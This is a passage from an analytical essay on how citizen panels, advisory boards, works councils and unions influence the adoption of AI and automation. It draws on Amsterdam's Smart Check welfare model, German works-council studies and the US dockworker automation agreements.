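Citizens' juries are about as large as consensus conferences, but the organizer normally sets the question and calls the witnesses. Involve's *Consensus conference* treats the citizens' control over both as the distinctive feature of the Danish method. In the planning cell, a related German method, several groups of about 25 people work through the same program, and the organizers combine their results. Bavaria's consumer protection minister commissioned 18 such groups, with 425 members in total, after outbreaks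 of mad cow disease. Hendriks sees a dilemma in this arrangement, because an official who commissions the advice is more likely to use it but also decides what the citizens discuss.

Citizens' assemblies are larger and last longer. France's convention on the climate had 150 members, chosen by lot, who met over several months in 2019 and 2020. In the United States, universities, science museums and nonprofit groups founded the ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology) network in 2010. It typically brings around a hundred people together for a day, seats them at small tables with a facilitator, and records their individual votes and reasons. It often works for an agency that has to make a decision. In 2014, for example, it held forums in Phoenix and Boston on NASA's plans for an asteroid mission. An agency gets a wider range of views this way than from fifteen people,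 but the participants have much less time to question anyone.

In all these formats, organizers recruit ordinary citizens rather than the people with most at stake. Hendriks argues that random selection is more likely to produce open-minded members. But random selection is also likely to leave out a small affected group. Amsterdam has about 930,000 residents and 35,000 welfare recipients, so a random panel of fifteen would have a roughly even chance of including no recipients. Its members would judge a welfare model mostly as taxpayers and neighbors.

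A panel of affected people brings direct experience, but someone has to decide who counts as affected. Fixdal (1997) found it unclear how to define the affected public. For benefits software, it could include current recipients, people wrongly refused benefits, applicants who gave up, and the clerks. Such a panel may also oppose the project from the start, which makes it easier for officials to dismiss its advice as predictable.

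### What evaluations have found

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some in depth and polled the public on its awareness of the conferences. Heierbacher reports, from what appears to be the same survey, that 75% of members knew about consensus conferences and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew about them, or about one in ten members overall, thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or to initiatives such as laws. These are politicians' impressions, and members may forget where an idea came from, so the true influence could be greater.

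A few individual cases look stronger. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research program. Heierbacher partly credits another conference for Denmark's 1992 ban on compulsory blood tests for job applicants. It is not known what parliament would have done in either case without the panel.

The first American consensus conference, on telecommunications and democracy, met at Tufts University in April 1997 and cost about $64,000. Seven to nine months later, Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panelists and all but two of the experts. When asked, none could name any effect the conference had had on laws, spending, regulations or other official decisions.

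The panel had no effect for several reasons. The organizers mainly wanted to find out whether the method would work in the United States. The panelists had heard which issues were coming before lawmakers and chose to discuss others. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before. The panel had ties to only two people connected with the federal government, neither of whom could decide anything, and a snowstorm kept a *New York Times* reporter away. Nine panelists said they had learned about telecommunications, but only four felt better able to influence policy. Guston's interviews were nearly complete, so the finding of no effect is solid for this panel, but it is weak evidence about panels that an agency commissions before making a decision. Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France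 and the United States and found that the potential of such panels differed considerably among the three political systems.

Research on assemblies has produced higher numbers. According to LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, the French government implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in modified form, leaving 29% unimplemented. The government preferred incentive-based recommendations to regulatory ones. An average across many assemblies is harder to find. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* draws 19 findings from 66 studies in 24 countries, but its purpose was to illustrate the effects of assemblies, not to measure how often governments follow their recommendations. Griessler (2026) reports that European climate policymakers adopted some results of citizen participation but did not always turn recommendations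 into policy.

### Why adoption does not prove influence

Counting adopted recommendations can overstate influence, just as counting retraining clauses in union contracts can. If the benefits agency carries out 14 of a panel's 20 recommendations but had already planned 12 of those 14, the adoption rate is 70%, but only two of the 20 recommendations, or 10%, reflect the panel's influence. Critics call this selective adoption cherry-picking, and the French government's preference for incentives is consistent with it. The "modified" category adds uncertainty because it can include both recommendations whose dates changed and recommendations that lost their main requirement.

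Even a government's reply can be a poor guide to what becomes of advice. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution made 12 recommendations for reforming the lower house of parliament. According to a table on politicalreform.ie, the government never formally responded, yet the house put most of the recommendations into effect in June 2016. The convention may have persuaded the parties, or they may have wanted the reforms anyway.

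Better evidence would combine a written plan that predates the advice, a recommendation that conflicts with that plan, and a change that the adopter cannot easily explain in another way. Amsterdam's experiment with welfare software comes fairly close, because the city disclosed an unusual amount about it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, which may delay her payments. By a city official's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people and find more real errors, and the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according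 to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An employee would still investigate each case the model flagged, so the model could not reject anyone.

The city had reasons to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

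That fall, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare policy. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists its objections:

- The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
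- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, the city dropped age and other variables that could introduce bias, and it reduced the total number to 15 in the final model. Those 15 included the applicant's assets and whether she had received benefits before. The city also says it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued the project, and the council withdrew from it.

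In May 2022 the city tested the model on about eleven months of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people with foreign nationality. The developers then changed the weight of past cases in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. In further tests this removed most of the gap between nationalities, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. The table combines results from Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

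| Who or what did the screening | Who was more likely to face a mistaken flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, test on past applications | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (by 14%) |
| Adjusted model, same kind of test | Little difference by nationality |
| Adjusted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

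Whether the model counted as biased depended on which measure the city chose. The city compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. In the first test this was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dut​ch applicants, so the model looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But among the people flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others were flagged wrongly, so by that measure the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a model generally cannot meet both standards. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A lay panel could reasonably discuss that value judgment, but the Participation Council had left by the time the test results came in.

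The pilot ran until August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Accounts of the model's performance conflict. The city says on its page that the model appeared to do better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly produced more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it published its code and the underlying totals, although it had to rely on the city to run its tests on the confidential records.

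Some of the failure could probably have been fixed. The model flagged people too readily because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to work on it.

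In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it later that month, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Groot Wassink said that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias" and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000.

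The Participation Council's clearest influence was on the variables. It objected to the use of age, and the city removed it. The city might have done so anyway, since any bias review after the childcare scandal would probably have questioned that variable. The Participation Council's influence on the decision to end the pilot is much less certain. According to the city's page, the elected council had the same concerns, but that doesn't show that the Participation Council influenced the outcome. Groot Wassink also had the pilot's results and De Zwart's advice, and either might have been enough reason to end it.

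Recipients still lacked a fair system after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers, who in its own analysis had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on problems such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living.

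### A Belgian panel and a Californian ordinance

In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to write a citizens' view of AI. Their advice came too late to shape the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because EU negotiators had agreed on its contents in December 2023. The panel could still influence how governments thought about AI, but no change to a law or to a particular AI system appears traceable to its report.

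Oakland, California, seeks advice on a decision that the city has to make anyway. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department needs the city council's approval to acquire surveillance technology. The department must first submit a proposed use policy and an impact report to the Privacy Advisory Commission, whose members are volunteers. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department may go to the council without one. In 2019 the council followed the commission's advice and banned city departments from using facial recognition. The police were not using live facial recognition at the time, so the ban prevented a future deployment rather than ending an existing one.

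The final decision still belongs to elected officials. In 2023, a similar board in San Diego advised against streetlight cameras and license plate readers for the police, but the city council approved them.

### Whether advice alone can change a deployment

The argument that participatory technology assessment can influence AI deployment without a veto depends on four premises. The advice has to come while the adopter can still change course, someone in authority has to respond to it, ignoring it has to be embarrassing, and the embarrassment has to threaten someone's position.

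Timing is hard to get right. Danish reports often reached parliament years before it took up an issue or a few months after it had decided, according to Heierbacher. Amsterdam consulted recipients two years into the design work but more than a year before the pilot. That was early enough to remove a variable, though probably too late to ask whether the city should be predicting errors at all. It was also too early for the best evidence, because the test that revealed the bias came two months after the council's letter. If the benefits agency consulted claimants, it would do better to ask them twice, before it invites bids and again when it has trial results.

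A duty to reply would help less than it seems to. openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens' assemblies* notes that governments or parliaments often have to respond to an assembly by a deadline, but that this doesn't settle who checks what they do next. Without such a duty, recommendations fairly often go unanswered. In 2019, Climate Home News' *Ireland's world-leading citizens' climate assembly* reported that the Irish assembly's work had helped shape the national climate plan, but that its recommendations on three other topics had received no response. DemNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* recommends a progress report after three months and then every six months, and suggests that a committee of former members monitor the results.

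An agency can satisfy all of this by politely refusing everything. The benefit of a reply depends on who reads it. Amsterdam's elected council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. If the city had had to send its councilors a public answer to the point about 3% of applications, they could have debated the project a year earlier. Oakland's ordinance goes further than requiring a reply by barring the department from proceeding until the council votes. A similar rule for benefits software could cause a three-month delay for an agency that had not planned ahead, at a cost of $600,000 in lost savings on the earlier figures. The board could not use that delay to bargain as a union could, but the agency would have a reason to bring the board a proposal it would quickly approve.

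Publicity can give an adopter a reason to listen even without such a rule, but panels struggle to attract it. Britain's first consensus conference generated 128 press reports after 18 months of preparation, with a full-time media officer. Guston found only a handful about the American one. In Amsterdam, the earlier childcare scandal had already alerted journalists and politicians to welfare algorithms, so the recipients did not have to create that interest. A panel on less notorious software could not count on the same attention.

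Elections matter mainly through the politicians who take up a cause. Amsterdam's welfare recipients are too few to decide an election, but two parties, GroenLinks and D66, requested an extra session on how Smart Check worked. Groot Wassink was thinking about criticism from other parties when he ended Smart Check. Politics can also work against the people affected, because many voters like the idea of catching fraud. Private companies don't answer to voters, so the effect of advice to an insurer or a landlord depends on customers and regulators instead.

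In Amsterdam all four premises held to some degree, but the advice still had limited effect. It could change a feature of the model but could not stop the project while the tests looked good. De Koning recalled that once the adjusted model seemed fair, "we could continue the process". Yet the council's objections on privacy and proportionality applied equally to a fair model. If the pilot had shown no bias and saved money, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, and the recipients could not have made the city negotiate over those objections.

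### The charge of tokenism

Critics call this kind of participation token, as Arnstein did when she ranked consultation among the forms that leave officials in charge. They think it can even strengthen the adopter. Amsterdam consulted Deloitte, its data protection officer, a data commission and the Participation Council, and only the last objected. An official could truthfully say that the city had asked the people affected. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected council, worried that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. Scheufele, in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*, doubts that public meetings are the right way to involve the public in science policy.

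Defenders reply that critics expect the wrong thing from these panels, which Hendriks describes as a complement to existing democratic decisions. Joss concludes that participation should support decision making, not replace it. On this view, a panel is already useful if citizens learn, experts have to explain their assumptions and officials hear something new. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, likewise value participation because it lets people deliberate about values and trade-offs. Defenders can also object to fifteen unelected people overruling a city council. De Koning thought the Participation Council was too afraid of another scandal ever to support Smart Check. If he was right, giving it a veto would have ended the project before anyone tested it.

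The point about elections is a good reason to deny a panel the final decision, but it does not justify leaving the panel's report unanswered or telling elected councilors about a project only when it is about to start. The defense based on learning is weaker when the panel consists of the people affected. Fifteen citizens who study telecommunications for a week may be glad to have learned something, but a welfare applicant who explains why a model is unfair wants the office to change it. Even on the American panel, some members thought such conferences could rebuild trust in government only if the government listened.

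Advisory bodies also depend on the institutions they advise. Denmark abolished its publicly funded Board of Technology, which continued from 2012 as a foundation that has to find its own income. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* links the change to a sharper divide between left and right, which had reduced politicians' demand for independent assessments. In January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink ended the pilot, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) promises a replacement and attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. Nothing in the decision connects it to Smart Check. Unlike these advisory bodies, a clerks' union cannot be dissolved by the public employer it deals with, although a legislature can take away its right to bargain.

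## What is measured when workers have a say over technology

A German company cannot abolish its works council, the body its employees elect to represent them, whereas Amsterdam could abolish its Participation Council. Employees may elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but many never do. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) reports that 41% of German workers had one in 2015, ranging from 9% in workplaces with up to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500. Researchers can therefore compare what happens when new machinery arrives at otherwise similar plants with and without a council.

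### What a German works council can compel

Suppose the benefits agency is a private German company with 100 clerks. (German public offices have staff councils, under separate laws.) The Works Constitution Act requires the company to inform and consult its works council about planned technology, which since 2021 has expressly included AI. If the company introduces fundamentally new working methods or plans large layoffs, it must also negotiate with the council over two documents.

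One document is a "reconciliation of interests", which covers whether, when and how the change will happen. If talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. For this document, the board can only suggest a compromise, which the company may reject. The other is a social plan, which compensates employees for their losses from the change, for example through severance pay or retraining. If the two sides cannot agree on one, the board writes it, and the company has to pay.

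The Act treats the two differently because it leaves business decisions to the employer, who bears the commercial risk, but does not let the employer pass the whole cost on to the staff. American effects bargaining makes the same division, but no board sets the compensation if talks fail. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the social plan is a liability rule. A common formula for severance is half a month's pay for each year of service. If the agency dismissed 30 clerks who earned $1,000 a week and had worked there for ten years, it would owe $650,000 under that formula, more than ten times the minimum American penalty of $60,000 for failing to bargain over the layoff.

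The company must seriously attempt a reconciliation of interests before it starts. If it does not, dismissed employees can claim additional severance, usually up to a year's pay. Regional labor courts disagree on whether they may also order the company to wait.

The council has a much stronger right over technical monitoring, because the employer needs its agreement to introduce or use equipment "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. Germany's Federal Labor Court has long read this to cover any equipment capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and in 2018 it applied the rule to an ordinary spreadsheet that recorded attendance. Software that logs which clerk corrected which draft would easily qualify. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for personnel executives, calls this right "a veto right, not a consultation right".

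The council's power is not quite a veto, because the conciliation board can issue a ruling in place of the council's agreement. But the company cannot declare an impasse and go ahead, as a private American employer can. It has to win its case before the board, which may take months, and a court can order it to stop using the software in the meantime. The board can restrict what the company records and who sees it, but it cannot order the company to keep processing applications by hand. The council can still use the delay to ask for other things. Findeisen and colleagues note that councils' powers are strong enough to make employers cooperate on matters outside those powers.

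The right also has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The court found that the employer had not introduced a means of monitoring employees, because it could not see what they typed. Companies can also bypass a council by reorganizing. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), an interview study of German firms, found that requiring council approval can protect employees' interests, but that some functions end up outside the local council's jurisdiction.

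### Whether representation slows adoption

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) sets out economists' reasons to expect that worker representation could either discourage or encourage firms to adopt technology. Representatives may delay a project by insisting on consultation. They may also wait until the firm has paid for a machine and then demand a share of the profit from it, a problem known as hold-up. A firm that expects this may not buy the machine. But strong representation can raise wages, which gives a firm more reason to replace people with machines. It can also help technology work, because employees who trust the firm are more willing to retrain and to explain how the job is really done.

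Belloc and colleagues tested these ideas on more than 20,000 workplaces in the European Union, surveyed in 2019. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. After adjusting for country, industry, size and other characteristics, they found that workplaces with representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools that analyze data to improve production or services. Relative to overall use, the difference is fairly large for robots, which 7% of all the workplaces used, and more modest for the digital tools, which 45% used.

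This pattern does not prove that representation causes adoption, so the researchers looked at Italy, where employees gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 workers. Firms with 15 and 16 workers are probably much alike in other ways, so a sudden difference at that size may be an effect of the right. Around the cutoff, representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no statistically significant effect on robots. It also increased training, with no sign of a change in hiring or departures. These results varied with the statistical method, and they apply to small firms, where representatives have different powers and face different managers than a council in a bank with 5,000 employees.

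Other evidence is less favorable. Cazes's review of this research cites a study that found lower robot use in OECD countries with higher union membership, and a German study that linked works councils to lower use of automation and digital technology. The German study found the opposite in workplaces with a lot of physically demanding work, where employees might welcome a machine that does the lifting. Some earlier studies of investment in general found that unionized firms invested less, and others found no difference.

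Findeisen and colleagues studied almost 12,000 German workplaces, of which 1.6% adopted robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. With size, industry and a few other characteristics held constant, the adoption rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in workplaces with a works council, with a margin of error from about 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. This estimate is too imprecise to show that works councils "do not hinder robot adoption", as the paper concludes, because it is consistent with no effect but also with a reduction of well over half.

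None of these studies measured the time between a firm's decision to adopt a technology and its first use. They recorded whether a workplace used the technology at the time of the survey or in a given year. A plant that installed a robot in September instead of May because of negotiations would still count as an adopter that year. The studies are therefore evidence about whether representation prevents adoption, but they can hardly detect delays of the length that Californian public employers face.

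A strong worker right over a particular technology need not prevent employers from adopting it either. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) studied digital monitoring in more than 21,000 European workplaces and found it more common where employees had representation. One possible reason is that staff object less to monitoring when someone they elected has negotiated what managers may do with the results.

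### What happens to jobs, pay and training

The evidence that representation changes the terms of adoption is stronger. Findeisen and colleagues followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants, from four years before a plant first used robots to three years afterward. They paired each worker in an adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant that never adopted, in the same broad industry and with the same council status. They then calculated:

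effect of the council = (adopters − non-adopters, with a council) − (adopters − non-adopters, without a council)

Plants with councils usually keep their workers longer even without robots. The subtraction removes that permanent difference and leaves the difference that appears when plants adopt robots.

In plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to be with the same employer three years later if the plant adopted robots than if it did not. Adopting robots brought no such gain in plants without a council. Four points is a substantial effect, since only about 12% of workers left their plant over the three years. For workers aged 55 and over, a council also raised the chance of having any job by 2 points. Younger workers who left mostly found other work, so a council made little difference to whether they were employed.

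Councils had no effect on average pay. But among workers in routine manual jobs, those with a council earned about 3.5% more after the robots arrived than they would have without one. The difference arose because their pay held steady while similar workers in plants without a council took cuts. German councils do not bargain over wages, but they can dispute the pay grade a firm assigns to a worker, and so resist a demotion when a robot takes over the skilled part of a job.

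The councils made a difference mainly where firms could easily replace workers. In regions and occupations with many job seekers for each vacancy, workers with a council were more likely to keep their jobs. Where replacements were scarce, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their staff, which fits the idea that employers short of labor wanted to keep their workers anyway.

The researchers also compared the plants themselves, using a smaller sample of first-time adopters. The table shows the gap between plants with a council and those without, after adjusting for size, industry, age and the share of highly skilled staff. An asterisk marks gaps that are unlikely to be due to chance.

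| Plants with a council, compared with others | Two to four years before | Year before and year of adoption | One to two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher* | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher* |
| New hires in half a year | 3 fewer | 7 fewer* | 4 fewer |

Plants with councils trained their existing staff and hired fewer new people. The share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was also 17 percentage points higher, and robots of this type are generally more productive. One explanation is that a firm that expects to keep and retrain its workers buys a robot only if the gain covers that cost. Such a firm would pass up projects that eliminate jobs for a small saving.

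These comparisons between plants are descriptive, as the researchers acknowledge, and each row is based on fewer than 300 plants. Plants with councils were already somewhat more productive, and better managers could account for both the training and the growth. The results on individual workers are more convincing because they start from each worker's own history. They would still be wrong if plants with councils tended to adopt robots for different reasons, such as to expand rather than cut costs. The researchers still found an effect on retention after allowing for differences in plant size and for investment in buildings and computers, though the estimate was less precise.

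### Surveys about AI itself

There is much less research on AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, the web page of a project on German works councils, describes the influence of worker voice on firms' use of AI as "largely unstudied". Most existing research comes from surveys taken at one point in time.

The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Cazes reports that, among workers who used AI, the share who said it had improved health and safety was 9 percentage points higher where the employer consulted staff or their representatives about new technology. She warns that the survey cannot establish causation, and that being consulted may make people feel better about AI even if nothing else has changed.

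Selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones, all the same size, and consultation has no effect. Eighty of the well-run firms consult their staff, but only 20 of the badly run ones do. In well-run firms 65% of workers say AI has made them safer, and in badly run firms 50% do. Then 62% of workers at firms that consult say AI has made them safer, compared with 53% at firms that don't, a gap of 9 points.

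Any study limited to adopters has another selection problem. If staff persuade an employer to drop a dangerous system, that system never appears in the survey, so firms that consult look better partly because their worst projects are missing. Consultation has a real effect in this case, but it prevents a deployment rather than improving one.

Cazes also used a European survey of 45,420 workplaces to see whether representation changes how technology affects working conditions. Where firms used what she classed as AI, exposure to heavy loads fell by 3 points more in workplaces with a works council than in those without representation. But her definition included robots that work alongside people, wearable sensors and any system that sets the pace of work, so the finding may have little to do with AI in an office. Where firms used software to monitor performance, representation was instead associated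 with more repetitive arm movements. Cazes suggests this may be because bad conditions had led workers to seek representation.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), which surveyed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and interviewed works council members at more than half of them. All the companies had a council, so the study can't compare them with companies that had none. In 2025, 53% of councils took part when the company introduced new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it. About half reported little involvement at any stage and had to fight for rights that the law already gave them.

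AI still spread quickly in these companies. In 2024 half of those surveyed had AI in everyday use, and a year later 62% did. Agreements on AI between management and councils also became more common, rising from 4 companies to 31. The samples differed, but among the 160 companies surveyed in both years the number rose from 2 to 12. These counts don't distinguish a promise to discuss AI from a rule that a board could enforce. The agreements did not stop AI from spreading, but they may have slowed it. Without a comparison to similar companies that lack councils, nobody can tell how fast it would have spread otherwise. The evidence on the Pennsylvania and Kaiser agreements has the same limitation.

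Among managers who reported productivity gains from AI, 40% said their companies had reduced staff, 70% said they had cut overtime, and 82% said they had put the time saved into better products and fewer errors. The survey doesn't show whether councils influenced these choices, because it gives no figures for companies without them. Councils have good reason to prefer less overtime to fewer colleagues, but many firms in 2024 and 2025 may also not have known yet how many people they could do without.

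Findings on individual influence are similar to those on representation. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analyzed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work in 2024. Workers in occupations suited to AI were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger for employees who had more say in how their workplace was organized. This difference remained when Henseke compared people in the same occupation and allowed for education, training and the content of their jobs. But the link was not significantly stronger in countries where employees have more say on average. Henseke measured how often managers consulted employees, not whether employees had a union or a council. The employees managers consult may also be the ones they trust to try new software.

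### Two bargains on the docks

The best-known American bargain over automation gave employers nearly everything they wanted on technology, for a price. In the 1950s, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union) enforced work rules on the West Coast docks. The rules set minimum gang sizes, limited the weight of each load and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. The union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that it could not keep machinery out forever and should sell the rules while they were still worth something.

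Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers could change these rules and bring in machines, provided they did not make the work unsafe or too onerous. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with the $1.5 million already set aside under an interim deal. The money paid for early retirement and for a guarantee of minimum weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the changes.

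The parties first tried to measure how much labor each change saved, so that the men could receive a share. This proved too difficult, so they settled on a fixed sum, and the employers kept any savings above it. Paul Hartman, an economist who studied the agreement, estimated that cargo handled per hour of work rose by roughly 40% between 1960 and 1965. Much of the early gain came from smaller gangs and heavier loads, which employers could introduce at once, rather than from new equipment. Trade grew so fast that the earnings guarantee was never needed. In 1966 the parties renewed the agreement for five years at $34.5 million, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee.

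That turned out to be bad timing for the union, because shipping containers, which let a few men with a crane do the work of several gangs, spread along the coast in the following years. The dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack and unpack containers, and won a new pay guarantee. The registered workforce shrank over the next two decades even as cargo volumes multiplied. Containers also transformed ports that had no such agreement, so the agreement does not explain all of the later productivity or job losses. Its clearest effect was on who bore the burden of change in the early years. Older men received money when they left, and no fully registered man was laid off.

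On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association has been much less willing to accept automation in exchange for money. Its 2018 contract banned fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction", and allowed semi-automated equipment only once both sides had agreed on staffing. The union struck for three days in October 2024 and went back to work after employers offered raises of about 62% over six years. Automation was the main issue left, and the two sides settled it in January 2025, a week before another strike could have begun.

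The resulting contract runs until September 30, 2030, and keeps the ban on full automation, which is a veto until then. Employers gained a clearer route to semi-automated cranes in exchange for additional union jobs, reportedly one for each new crane. No study appears to have measured the effect on jobs or productivity yet. A simple comparison with automated ports elsewhere would not isolate that effect, since ports also differ in space, rail links and mix of cargo.

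Both unions started out able to make it very expensive for employers to bring in machines. The West Coast union used that power mostly to get money and security for its current members, while the East Coast union has used it mostly to keep jobs that machines might otherwise do. By the earlier bargaining calculation, a power to refuse is worth far more than a power to delay. The employers' $29 million was partly payment for rules that the West Coast union could have defended for some years, and the benefits clerks have no such rules to give up in exchange for money.

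### From cranes and robots to software

A robot or a crane is a large purchase that a company plans and installs on a known date, so workers' representatives can negotiate before it is in use. AI often arrives with no such purchase, plan or date. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024 and found that 64% used AI tools at work, though only 20% did so frequently. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced the tool they considered most important.

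A council or union that negotiates over what the employer introduces would therefore miss most of this use. But the tools employers introduce matter more to working conditions. Employees with employer-provided tools used them more often, received more training, reported larger productivity gains and were also more likely to be supervised by AI. An agency that installs software to draft every decision can change quotas and staffing for all its clerks, whereas a clerk who privately asks a chatbot to shorten a letter changes little for her colleagues.

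The hold-up theory should also apply less to AI. A firm that has spent millions on a crane cannot easily get its money back, which strengthens a union that makes demands afterward, whereas a firm that pays for software by the month can cancel. Employers therefore have less reason to avoid AI for fear of later union demands. The union also has less bargaining power, unless the firm has reorganized its work around the software and would find it hard to go back.

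The terms that worked for robots are less suited to AI, which changes faster. In the German plants, training rose around the year of adoption and then fell back, which suits a machine that does the same job for ten years. Software that drafts simple approvals this year may handle disputed refusals next year, and a clerk retrained to check those refusals would then need retraining again. The West Coast dockworkers had a similar problem when they gave up their earnings guarantee just before containers arrived, though the main technology was fairly predictable over the five years between their contracts.

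Still, in the older studies, employers kept workers they could easily have replaced when an elected body had legal powers over how they treated staff, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to robots. Whether it extends to AI depends partly on whose jobs are at risk. The German workers were production staff who had been in their jobs for at least two years. If a company uses AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners, a council could protect every existing employee while the company's total number of jobs still falls.

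## Affected people whom these arrangements leave out

A works council can save every current employee's job while the company stops hiring, but nobody represents the people the company would have hired. They are an affected group, meaning a set of people whose work, income or treatment changes substantially, and in a similar way, because an organization uses an AI system. The change may be good or bad, and the people need not know one another or have any legal relationship with the organization.

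The table applies this definition to the benefits agency.

| Group | What the system changes for them | Right to be heard before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Tasks, quotas and perhaps their jobs | Bargaining over effects, through their union |
| Claimants | Speed and accuracy of decisions | Usually none |
| People the agency would have hired | Whether there is a job to apply for | None |
| Contractors, such as freelance interpreters | How much work the agency gives them | None beyond their own contracts |
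| Taxpayers | Public spending | A vote, and any public hearings on the budget |

Taxpayers don't meet the definition because the effect on each of them is too small. The system saves $7.2 million over three years, which in a state with five million taxpayers comes to $1.44 each. If changes that small counted, nearly everyone would count as affected by everything the agency did, and the agency would have no particular group to consult.

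Claimants are clearly affected, but they may fall into two groups. Someone with regular payslips gets her money sooner, while a seasonal worker whose income the software misreads may be wrongly refused. Either can appeal her own case afterward, but that gives her no say over the system. Occasionally a court does intervene in the system itself. In 2018 an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had adopted it without proper public notice. The argument about notice works best when software changes what people are entitled to, and less well when it only drafts decisions under existing rules.

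An interpreter who works for an outside company could join a union there, but the union would bargain with her employer, not with the agency that is replacing her. A person the agency never hired is in the weakest position. She might have a discrimination claim if software had rejected her application, but there was no vacancy to apply for.

### How many workers have a union

Most American workers lack even the clerks' limited rights. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026), unions represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers in 2025, or 11.2%, including 1.8 million who were not members. Union membership was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. The figures exclude October, when a government shutdown interrupted the survey.

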